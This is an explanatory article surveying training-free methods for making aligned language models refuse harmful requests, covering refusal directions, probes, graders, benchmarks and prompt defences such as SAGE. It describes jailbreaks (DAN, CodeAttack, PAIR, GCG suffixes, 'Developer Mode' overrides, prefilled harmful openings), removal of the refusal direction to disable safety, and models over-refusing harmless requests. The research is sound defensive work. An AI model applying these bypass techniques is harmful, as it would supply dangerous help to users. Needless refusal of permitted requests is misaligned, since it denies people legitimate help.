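# Making aligned language models safer without training, by using what they already know

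## Refusal, its two kinds of error, and what counts as training-free

An aligned language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, is a text-generating neural network that its developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help. These models make two kinds of error. They may explain how to commit a crime when the request is disguised, and they may refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. Developers can correct this with more training, but that takes data, graphics processors and time. Training-free methods instead change the text the model receives, how it picks words, its internal calculations while it runs, or in some cases its weights (the billions of numbers set during training), all without further training. Researchers hope these methods will work because there is evidence that many models already represent a request as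 harmful even when they answer it.

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 27 papers in this young field, all from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Of these, 22 addressed unsafe answers or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an aligned model answer a request it would normally refuse.

### From prompt to answer

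A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often around thirty. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as follows, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

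$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The vector at a given layer is the token's activation there. Each layer only adds to this vector, so anyone who controls the running model can add to it as well, and the later layers will process the result.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates refusals in the same way as any other text, and the logits at the first few positions largely determine whether a reply opens with an apology or with "Sure".

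Chat models also use a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. The tokens that open the assistant's turn are called the assistant header. By the end of the header, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply, so this is a natural place to look for a decision about refusing. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements on the template tokens that follow the request.

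### How training produces refusals

Pre-training on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue almost anything, including harmful material. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good replies, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a later and simpler variant, learns from the compared pairs without the second model. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how developers use these pairs for safety, by including harmful requests for which the refusal is preferred and harmless requests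 for which the helpful answer is preferred.

The model learns cues from such data, and some of them have nothing to do with harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces needless refusals to these cues. Harmful training requests also contain innocent wording, which the model learns to associate with refusal, so it turns down harmless requests that share that wording. In a clear example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), Llama 2 was asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and declined to advise on harming "any living being, including a Python process".

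The choice of training method also affects how a model produces refusals internally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods on three models and found that different internal computations led to the refusals. The model's architecture separately affected how reliably refusal could be steered. A method that acts on internals may therefore work well on one model and poorly on another.

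### Two errors, two rates

An aligned model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, call these under-refusal and over-refusal, and illustrate them with "How can I rob a casino?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?". The usual measures are:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{harmful requests}}, \qquad \text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests}}$$

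Lower is better for both attack success rate and over-refusal rate, but neither means much alone. A model that refuses every prompt, harmful or harmless, has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but its over-refusal rate of 100% makes it useless. A model that answers every prompt has the scores reversed. A safety method might lower an ordinary model's attack success rate from 10% to 2% while raising its over-refusal rate from 5% to 30%. This looks excellent if only the attack success rate is reported.

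The trade looks worse in real traffic, where most requests are harmless. If 100 requests in 10,000 are harmful and the rates carry over, the same method prevents 8 harmful answers and causes 2,475 extra refusals of harmless requests. Whether that is worth it depends on what the 8 answers would have enabled, and perhaps it is if they would have given instructions on nerve agents.

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content on harmful ones (r = −0.032), so one rate could not stand in for the other. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one test set and still produced unsafe content on 11.7% of the harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. With only 21 models the estimate is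 imprecise, and a true correlation of 0.4 in either direction would not be surprising. The correlation also compares different models, and pushing a single model towards refusal can still raise one error while lowering the other.

### Grading the answers

Measuring either rate requires judging every reply, and there are usually too many for people to read. The simplest grader is a list of phrases: a reply that contains "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" counts as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues used such a list but noted that a reply without the phrases may still be incoherent or harmless. Phrase matching can also count a detailed harmful answer as a refusal, because a widely used list of 37 phrases includes "never" and "is not". Si and colleagues graded refusals by phrase matching, so these errors may affect their safety figures.

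Classifiers such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier are language models fine-tuned to label text as harmful or safe. Some researchers instead give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging the text. Human labels serve as the reference, mostly on a small sample.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much the choice of grader matters. It compared eight graders on the same replies from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. By one human annotator's labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The graders also disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 3 as safer, while OpenAI's moderation service rated Llama 2 as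 safer, partly because the service flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Some of this is error, but some is disagreement about what harm is. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story, the attack counts as a success under one standard, while under another the story is just a joke. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

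Large effects appear whichever grader is used. In the same experiment, removing the refusal direction (a pattern in the activations, explained below) was more effective than GCG by at least 58 percentage points according to all eight graders. So a three-point gap between two methods in different papers means very little, but a fall from 80% to 10% is probably real.

That holds only if the grader is accurate, and small general-purpose models often are not. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four graders with human majority labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. These figures imply that people judged about 45% of the replies harmful, while the classifier would have reported about 53% and the weakest model about 3%.

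Careful researchers therefore check their grader. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) had two raters label a sample by hand, and Llama Guard 3's labels matched their consensus on 94.8% of the 97 replies compared. All five of its errors overstated the attacker's success. Refusals are easier to grade than harm. When Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models from different developers, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models and test sets, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356.

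### Test sets

Over-refusal figures have a different weakness because they depend heavily on the prompts. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in a set called OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in another set, XSTest. The harmless prompts in both sets resemble harmful ones. XSTest pairs them with unsafe prompts of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects borderline requests in much larger numbers. Some studies instead measure over-refusal on everyday instructions, usually from a collection called Alpaca. This is a much milder test, since few everyday instructions resemble harmful requests.

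AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench and JailbreakBench (100 requests) contain mostly plain requests for harmful help. WildJailbreak and collections of prompts from public forums contain requests disguised by role-play or other means, and researchers can also run an attack such as GCG on the plain requests. A model may do well on one kind and badly on the other. The most common test of general ability is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In the survey by Si and colleagues, eight of the 27 papers used AdvBench and five used XSTest.

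Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) argue in *PatchBench* that averages over unrelated prompts miss the errors that matter most. They start from a harmful prompt that the model actually answered and generate 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but are paraphrased, translated, oddly punctuated or misspelled. The other ten are harmless but copy the original's structure or reuse its alarming words. After a good repair, the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones.

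### Four grades of "training-free"

Some researchers define "training-free" more strictly than others. Si and colleagues exclude any method that computes gradients (the calculations training uses to adjust a network), even for a small helper component. A looser definition excludes only methods that apply gradient updates to the language model's own weights. It covers four rather different kinds of work.

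| Grade | What the developer prepares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text only | Instructions or sample dialogues in plain language | The prompt |
| Vectors from forward passes | Average activations on a few dozen to a few hundred prompts | Activations, to read and to change |
| Probe or linear map beside a frozen model | A small component fitted to labelled activations | Activations, to read and sometimes to change |
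| Weights edited by formula | Typically a vector as above, then a matrix calculation | Weights |

Prompt methods only require changing the text given to the model. A developer might add a reminder to be responsible, or a few examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Customers of a closed commercial model can do this as easily as anyone else.

The second grade uses forward passes, which are runs of the model that leave its weights alone. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

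$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They tested the candidates from different layers and positions on a further 32 prompts of each kind and kept the best one as the refusal direction. Removing it from the activations stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga can be dangerous. Changing activations in this way while the model runs is called activation steering.

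A linear probe does require fitting. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a single score, here for whether the model should refuse. Chang and colleagues fitted theirs on 1,188 labelled prompts, with the language model frozen. By the strict definition that is training, though on a tiny scale. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, notes that probes often perform poorly on tasks and data unlike those they were fitted on.

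Editing a model's weights makes the change permanent. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and used a formula to build it into every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edited model runs as fast as the original and needs no extra software.

Methods that change token choice don't fit neatly into this scheme. Many of them need no preparation beyond a second prompt, which puts them in the first grade, but they do need the logits. Commercial interfaces may reveal only the scores of the few most probable tokens, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) shows by simulation that this can be too little for a method that tracks particular words. Some decoding methods also consult a fine-tuned copy of the model, so they are training-free in neither sense. Only the company that runs a closed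 model, not its customers, can read its activations and edit its weights.

An external guard model, such as Llama Guard, classifies what goes into or comes out of the language model, using knowledge of harm from its own training. A probe also depends on human labels, so the line between the two approaches is not perfectly sharp. But a probe of a few thousand numbers can only pick out a distinction that the language model's activations already contain, while a guard model has billions of weights and can learn its own. A guard can screen the traffic of any model, whereas Chang and colleagues had to fit a new probe for each model.

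## What the model already knows about a request before it answers

Most training-free methods rest on the idea that the model "knows" a request is harmful and answers it anyway. Researchers use "knows" for three findings. The model may classify the request correctly when asked. Its activations may differ between harmful and harmless requests, so that a probe can tell them apart. Or an internal signal of harm may affect the reply, which researchers can check by changing the signal and seeing whether the reply changes. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

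### Judging a request and answering it

*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on the same 500 jailbreak prompts in two ways, once by asking the model to judge whether the prompt was harmful and once by sending it the prompt as a user would. The prompts came from ReNeLLM, a technique that rewords a harmful request and hides it in an ordinary task, such as filling in the missing cells of a table. A GPT model graded the replies.

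| Model | Judged the prompt harmful | Gave a safe reply | Judged it harmful but answered harmfully | Failed at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B classified 84% of the prompts as harmful but resisted 8%. With DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, Llama-3.1-8B classified every prompt as harmful but resisted 34%. Larger models aren't necessarily safer. Llama-3.1-70B classified prompts much more accurately than the 8B model but still gave fewer safe replies, possibly because it was also better at the task used to disguise the request.

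The last column shows the lowest share of harmful answers that a method could reach by only turning these judgements into refusals. If Qwen2.5-7B refused every prompt it judged harmful, its share of harmful answers would fall from about 92% to 13.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's share would fall less, from 47% to 20.8%.

All 500 prompts were harmful, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100%, but so would a model that called every prompt harmful. Asking "is this harmful?" also changes the input by directing the model towards the hidden request. A correct verdict therefore shows that the model can recognise harm when asked, but not whether it does so when it is just answering.

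Ding and colleagues found signs that models use this knowledge less when answering a request than when judging whether it is harmful. They deleted words from the prompts to find the 15 that most affected the output, then measured how much of the original harmful request was among them. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the share was 16% when the model was answering and 33% when it was judging. In one disguised request about hacking a government database, the influential words included "Create" and "Summarize" during answering, and "stealing" and "hacking" during judging. Their defence prompt, SAGE, makes the model judge the request before it replies.

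### Reading harm from activations

A probe reads activations while the model processes the request as usual, so it doesn't require asking the model a question. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) fitted linear probes at 15 places in every layer of an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, which its makers had fine-tuned for helpfulness without safety constraints. On the AEGIS-2 benchmark, the probes at most of the 15 places matched or beat the published accuracy of specialised guard models, all of which scored below 82%.

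The best place was inside the attention part of the layer. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own way of picking information from earlier tokens. This model has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. Averaged over all heads, accuracy here was the lowest of the 15 places, but the best individual heads gave the strongest signal anywhere. For a head with output $a$, the probe computes

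$$p = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

where $w$ holds 128 fitted weights, $b$ is a fitted constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues kept the 16 most accurate heads out of 1,024 and averaged their probabilities into one risk score, which their defence then uses to adjust the logits. The whole detector has about 2,000 fitted numbers.

The probabilities rose and fell from token to token through the prompt. On malicious prompts, the probabilities from the 16 heads converged at the last template tokens, immediately before the reply. They did not converge as clearly on harmless prompts, perhaps because harmless prompts have less in common with one another.

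The score, computed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations, classified an average of 91.9% of prompts correctly across 13 test sets, compared with 92.0% for GPT-5-mini. It was less accurate where alarming words were not a reliable sign of harm. On a set that pairs forbidden questions with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, its accuracy was 79%, compared with 76% for GPT-5-mini. Results also depended heavily on the fitting data. Probes fitted on the researchers' own collection reached only 72% on AEGIS-2, and Song and colleagues credit half of their method's success to that collection.

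Song and colleagues argue that the signal comes from pre-training. Their first evidence is that the uncensored model refused, or gave only slightly helpful replies to, more than 45% of harmful requests. This is weak, since a slightly helpful reply may just be a bad one. Their comparison of probes is better evidence. They fitted separate probes on the instruct, uncensored, safety-tuned and deliberately malicious versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random vectors of 128 numbers rarely have a similarity above 0.265, but many of the probes did, across all four versions, so the later fine-tuning seems to have left a common representation in place.

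A model's representation of harmfulness may not be complete before alignment training. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* extracted directions from successive training checkpoints of the OLMo model and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late pre-training had modest effects of the expected kind, and directions from any later stage worked much better. Pre-training may teach the model a rough distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which post-training then ties to behaviour.

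### Changing the signal

Probes show what information can be decoded from a model's activations, but researchers have to intervene on those activations to find out what the model uses. The standard example uses the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues derived in 2024 as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

Suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that harmful prompts averaged $(1,3)$ and harmless prompts $(1,1)$. Then

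$$r = (1,3) - (1,1) = (0,2), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} = (0,1)$$

The first number has the same average in both groups, so it cancels, whatever it represents. The second number separates the groups, so the direction points along it. The length of $r$ shows how far apart the groups are, and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

Adding $r$ to the activation of a harmless prompt at $(1.2, 0.9)$ moves it to $(1.2, 2.9)$, among the harmful ones. Removal uses a projection:

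$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r}$$

Removal moves a harmful prompt from $(0.8, 3.1)$ to $(0.8, 0)$, which puts its second number below the harmless average of 1. Harmless prompts also get a second number of zero, so removal erases the distinction between the two kinds of prompt rather than making one look like the other.

Arditi and colleagues chose one direction from candidates at different layers and template positions, partly by how little it changed the model's other behaviour. They added it at a single layer but removed it at every layer and token, so that later layers could not reintroduce it. The procedure worked on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

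The models do use this signal, but it is harder to say what it represents. An aligned model refuses most plainly harmful requests and answers most everyday ones, so subtracting one group's average from the other's mixes harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the meaning of their directions "remains unclear" and that the directions might represent harm or danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a later variant, which subtracts the average for prompts the model did not refuse from the average for prompts it refused. This targets refusal more directly, though the two groups will usually still differ in harmfulness.

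### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Looking at the model's mistakes makes it possible to separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused, and compared their activations with those of other requests. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, a few positions later, they were closer to those for requests that the model was going to answer. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

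The harmfulness direction is taken from the end of the request, and the refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that they have different effects.

Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have different effects. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replies "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

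The cake example is weaker evidence than it seems, because "No" is also a refusal-like word. If the refusal direction simply makes such words more likely, the reply would stay "No" even if the model's underlying judgement had changed. A reader raised a related concern under Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post, pointing out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words. Their bomb example is better evidence that the direction doesn't represent harm. The model normally replies "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the reply to "No", which denies that a request to make a bomb could cause harm, and a direction that represented harm would be very unlikely to do that.

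Ding and colleagues also read the last token at the final layer and found that jailbreaks moved a request's activation towards the harmless side, while an added instruction to judge the request moved it back. If the last token mostly carries the decision to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found, the model may still have recognised the jailbroken request as harmful and lost only the refusal.

Some jailbreaks, however, suppress the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three attacks. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal. Training-free methods are built for this case. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both signals, so its prompts looked much like harmless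 ones. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still answered. This result fits poorly with the idea that a single refusal direction determines whether the model refuses.

These readings come from layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. The two directions largely coincide around layer 12, so a method for distinguishing harmfulness from refusal has to use the model's later layers.

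Once the model began its reply, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harmful content while writing it, too late to change course. But they derived this later direction by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones, so the signal may show only that the text now contains harmful material, not that the model recognises it as harmful.

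### One direction or several

Refusal may not be a single thing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including declining requests for help with crime, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, a few pairs of directions were close to perpendicular, but the cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. That is considerable overlap, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have similarities within a few hundredths of zero.

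As any of the 11 directions was added more strongly, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportion for every direction. The style of refusal varied by direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or unsupported requests.

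Different refusal vectors seem to work through largely the same connections between a model's components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared a difference of means with vectors trained in two other ways. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections through which they acted overlapped by about 90% or more, and one vector's set could replace another's. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer carried 85% of the effect. This overlap may make refusal easier to trigger, but harder to trigger selectively.

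### Why the signal goes unused

If a model represents a request as harmful, why does it not refuse? Part of the answer is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with the base models from which their developers had made them. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ already written out, and at each position $k$ measured how far the two models disagreed about the next token:

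$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's probability distribution over the next token and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. The divergence $D_k$ is zero when the aligned and base models agree exactly, and it grows as they differ more. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

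Two further experiments fit this. Without any safety training, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because text that opens like that rarely goes on to give instructions. When they started the aligned models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

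Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write model replies refuse at the start and would find it odd to refuse halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what would follow one. Qi and colleagues tested older models, Llama 2 and the first Gemma. They also showed that training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals makes the safety behaviour extend further into the reply, so newer models may be less shallow.

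Together with Zhao and colleagues' results, this means that a model's representation of harm can trigger a refusal only during a short span, roughly from the end of the request to the first few words of the reply. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens after the request, models refused significantly fewer harmful requests. A jailbreak that dictates the opening of the reply, or supplies a table to fill in, can prevent a refusal while leaving the model's representation of harm intact.

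An attack can also keep the refusal signal from forming. Arditi and colleagues studied how an optimised suffix affected the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Those heads normally drew on the words of the harmful request, but the suffix made them draw on it instead, and the refusal signal fell to about the level of a harmless request. They tested only one suffix on one model, but the result agrees with what Ding and colleagues found about influential words.

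Even a change of grammar can be enough to avoid refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares statements that a model refuses with versions that put the same content as a question and then affirm it. Some of these versions escaped refusal although they endorsed the same proposition. In 13 such cases, the researchers intervened on the internal difference that remained between the two versions, and refusal returned in 12. They had selected these cases because they showed the mismatch, so the result doesn't measure how common it is.

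### How far "knowledge" is the right word

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Requests for bombs and requests for cakes use different words, and the model has to represent those words to reply at all, so a probe could succeed by picking up vocabulary. Probes also work at nearly every place in the network, as one would expect if the information were present but unused. People supply the labels, so the boundary a probe draws between harmful and harmless partly reflects the annotators' judgments. High accuracy on prompts with similar wording is better evidence (Song and colleagues' score was 93% accurate on XSTest), and interventions such as Zhao and colleagues' are better still.

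The most serious counter-evidence concerns what models can judge when asked. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They collected a model's answers to jailbreak prompts and had Llama Guard 3 label each one safe or unsafe. Then they gave the model the safety rules and asked it to label the same answers, both before and after alignment training. They scored the model's labels by F1, which falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

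A model can evidently learn to produce safe answers without becoming able to tell which answers are safe. Alignment training steadily lowered the attack success rate but did not improve the models' verdicts on whether answers were safe. The F1 score for those verdicts fell at each stage of training for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and stayed near random guessing for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Ding and colleagues asked about requests, which are often easier to judge than answers, so this doesn't refute their result. The two DeepSeek models are also small and had little safety training, and the labels came from another model, so they are open to dispute. But Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms, which Ding and colleagues could not. Some of the near-perfect judging scores in the table above might be lower on a test that included harmless prompts.

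Zhang and colleagues then trained models only on verification, using about 6,000 examples with verdicts from Claude 4 Sonnet. The models became more resistant to jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the training data, although no example showed them how to refuse. Better judgement led to better behaviour, but these models had to learn that judgement from a stronger model, so a prompt or steering vector would have had little to draw on before the training.

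## Prompts that make the model judge a request first

If a model answers a disguised harmful request but can recognise the harm when prompted, the obvious remedy is to ask it whether the request is harmful. A developer can do this by adding instructions around the user's message, without access to the model's internals. Researchers have tried methods ranging from a one-line reminder to a separate review of the finished answer.

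### From a reminder to a second look

Self-Reminder requires little judgement from the model. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put one instruction to be "a responsible ChatGPT" before the user's message and another after it. They tested this on 580 prompts that combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with 10 harmful instructions. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 19% for ChatGPT and from 20% to 5% for GPT-4, but only from 87% to 70% for Vicuna, a chat model trained with little emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder only helps a model that has already learned the relevant values. Jailbreaks that forbade warnings or talk of responsibility were among the hardest to stop, which is unsurprising because they contradict the reminder.

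Researchers still use the method as a baseline, sometimes with the original wording. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and keeps the original instruction to be a responsible ChatGPT.

In-Context Defense, from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), gives the model an example instead of an instruction. It precedes the user's message with an invented exchange in which someone asks for something plainly harmful and the assistant refuses. The model has to infer from this example what else it should refuse.

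In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that jailbreaks succeed because training never makes clear whether helpfulness or safety takes priority when they conflict. Their Goal Prioritization prompt explicitly ranks safety first and gives two examples: a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. It also has the model write brief "internal thoughts" about the ranking before its final response. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts, this lowered ChatGPT's attack success rate from 66.4% to 3.6%, compared with 28.1% under Self-Reminder. Leaving out either the examples or the thoughts raised the rate to about 11%.

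Smaller models gained less safety and lost more answer quality. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 19% for the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, but only from 58% to 35% for the 7-billion one. On a set of harmless questions, the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the smaller Vicuna's answers to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 72.5% to 50%. For GPT-4's answers, the rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.5%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows instructions.

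Intention Analysis makes the model say what the user wants before it replies. In the original version, from Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, this takes two calls to the model:

$$R_1 = \mathrm{LLM}(I_1 \oplus P), \qquad R_2 = \mathrm{LLM}(I_1 \oplus P,\; R_1,\; I_2)$$

Here $P$ is the user's message and $\oplus$ joins two texts. $I_1$ is an instruction to identify the essential intention behind the message, with attention to safety, ethics and law, and $R_1$ is the model's answer. $I_2$ is then an instruction to write a reply that follows safety policy, and the user sees only that reply, $R_2$. The prompt never spells out the policy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that spelling it out added overhead for little benefit, and they believe that training already gives models a sense of what is unsafe.

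Their results complicate Xie and colleagues' explanation for Vicuna. Over five attacks, Intention Analysis cut the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna's average attack success rate from 79% to 3%, while Self-Reminder cut it only to 48%. So Vicuna could recognise far more harm than it did with just a reminder. Intention Analysis also increased the time per prompt from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds and made some models less helpful. Llama-3-8B's win rate on everyday instructions fell from 79% to 70%.

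This approach is vulnerable because the model has to read the jailbreak to analyse it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) shows a one-call version of Intention Analysis failing on a message that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and imitate a "Developer Mode". The method also did poorly against AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks by repeated mutation and selection, and GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on human-written ones.

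In Self-Examination, from *LLM Self Defense* (2023), the model replies as usual, then a second call shows it the reply and asks whether the reply describes harmful behaviour. If the answer is yes, the software sends a stock refusal instead. The second call can leave out the jailbreak, and instructions for a bomb look harmful whatever story led up to them. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested the general idea on more models and found that they could identify attacked inputs and outputs accurately, even with adversarial suffixes that defeated Llama Guard. It also notes that the evaluating model can itself be attacked.

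### SAGE: two checks and a rule

SAGE, the method of Ding and colleagues, fits the judgement and the reply into one call. About a hundred words of instructions precede the user's message, and they take the model through three steps:

1. **Semantic check.** Look for harmful content, explicit or implicit, and for attempts to get around ethical guidelines.
2. **Task-structure check.** Break a nested or complicated request into its basic parts, and see whether an innocent-looking task contains a harmful one.
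3. **Response rule.** If either check finds anything harmful, reply "I cannot assist with this request because" and give the reason. If the request is completely safe, help.

One test prompt asks the model to improve a table by adding detail to its "description" column. The table's heading is about mail fraud, and its rows list the steps for committing it. Editing a table is harmless, so the second check has to judge what the model would write in the cells separately from the editing task.

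Because SAGE doesn't make the model write out its analysis, the model's verdict on the request has to appear in the first words of its reply, which is also where safety training has most of its effect.

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered, using two of the harder attacks. With the full prompt, the attack success rate was between 0% and 2% on all three open models. Without the checks, it rose to 84% for Gemma-2, 28% for Qwen2.5 and 35% for Llama-3.1. Without the response rule, it rose to 87%, 58% and 15%, respectively. They take this as evidence that judgement doesn't lead to refusal unless the prompt connects the two. That is probably right in part, but their measure exaggerates the effect, because they graded replies by phrase matching and the response rule supplies one of the phrases. Without the rule, 86% of Gemma-2's replies to CodeAttack counted as successful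 attacks. Most of those must have been harmless text that didn't say "I cannot", because GPT-4o gave Gemma-2's replies an average harm score of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

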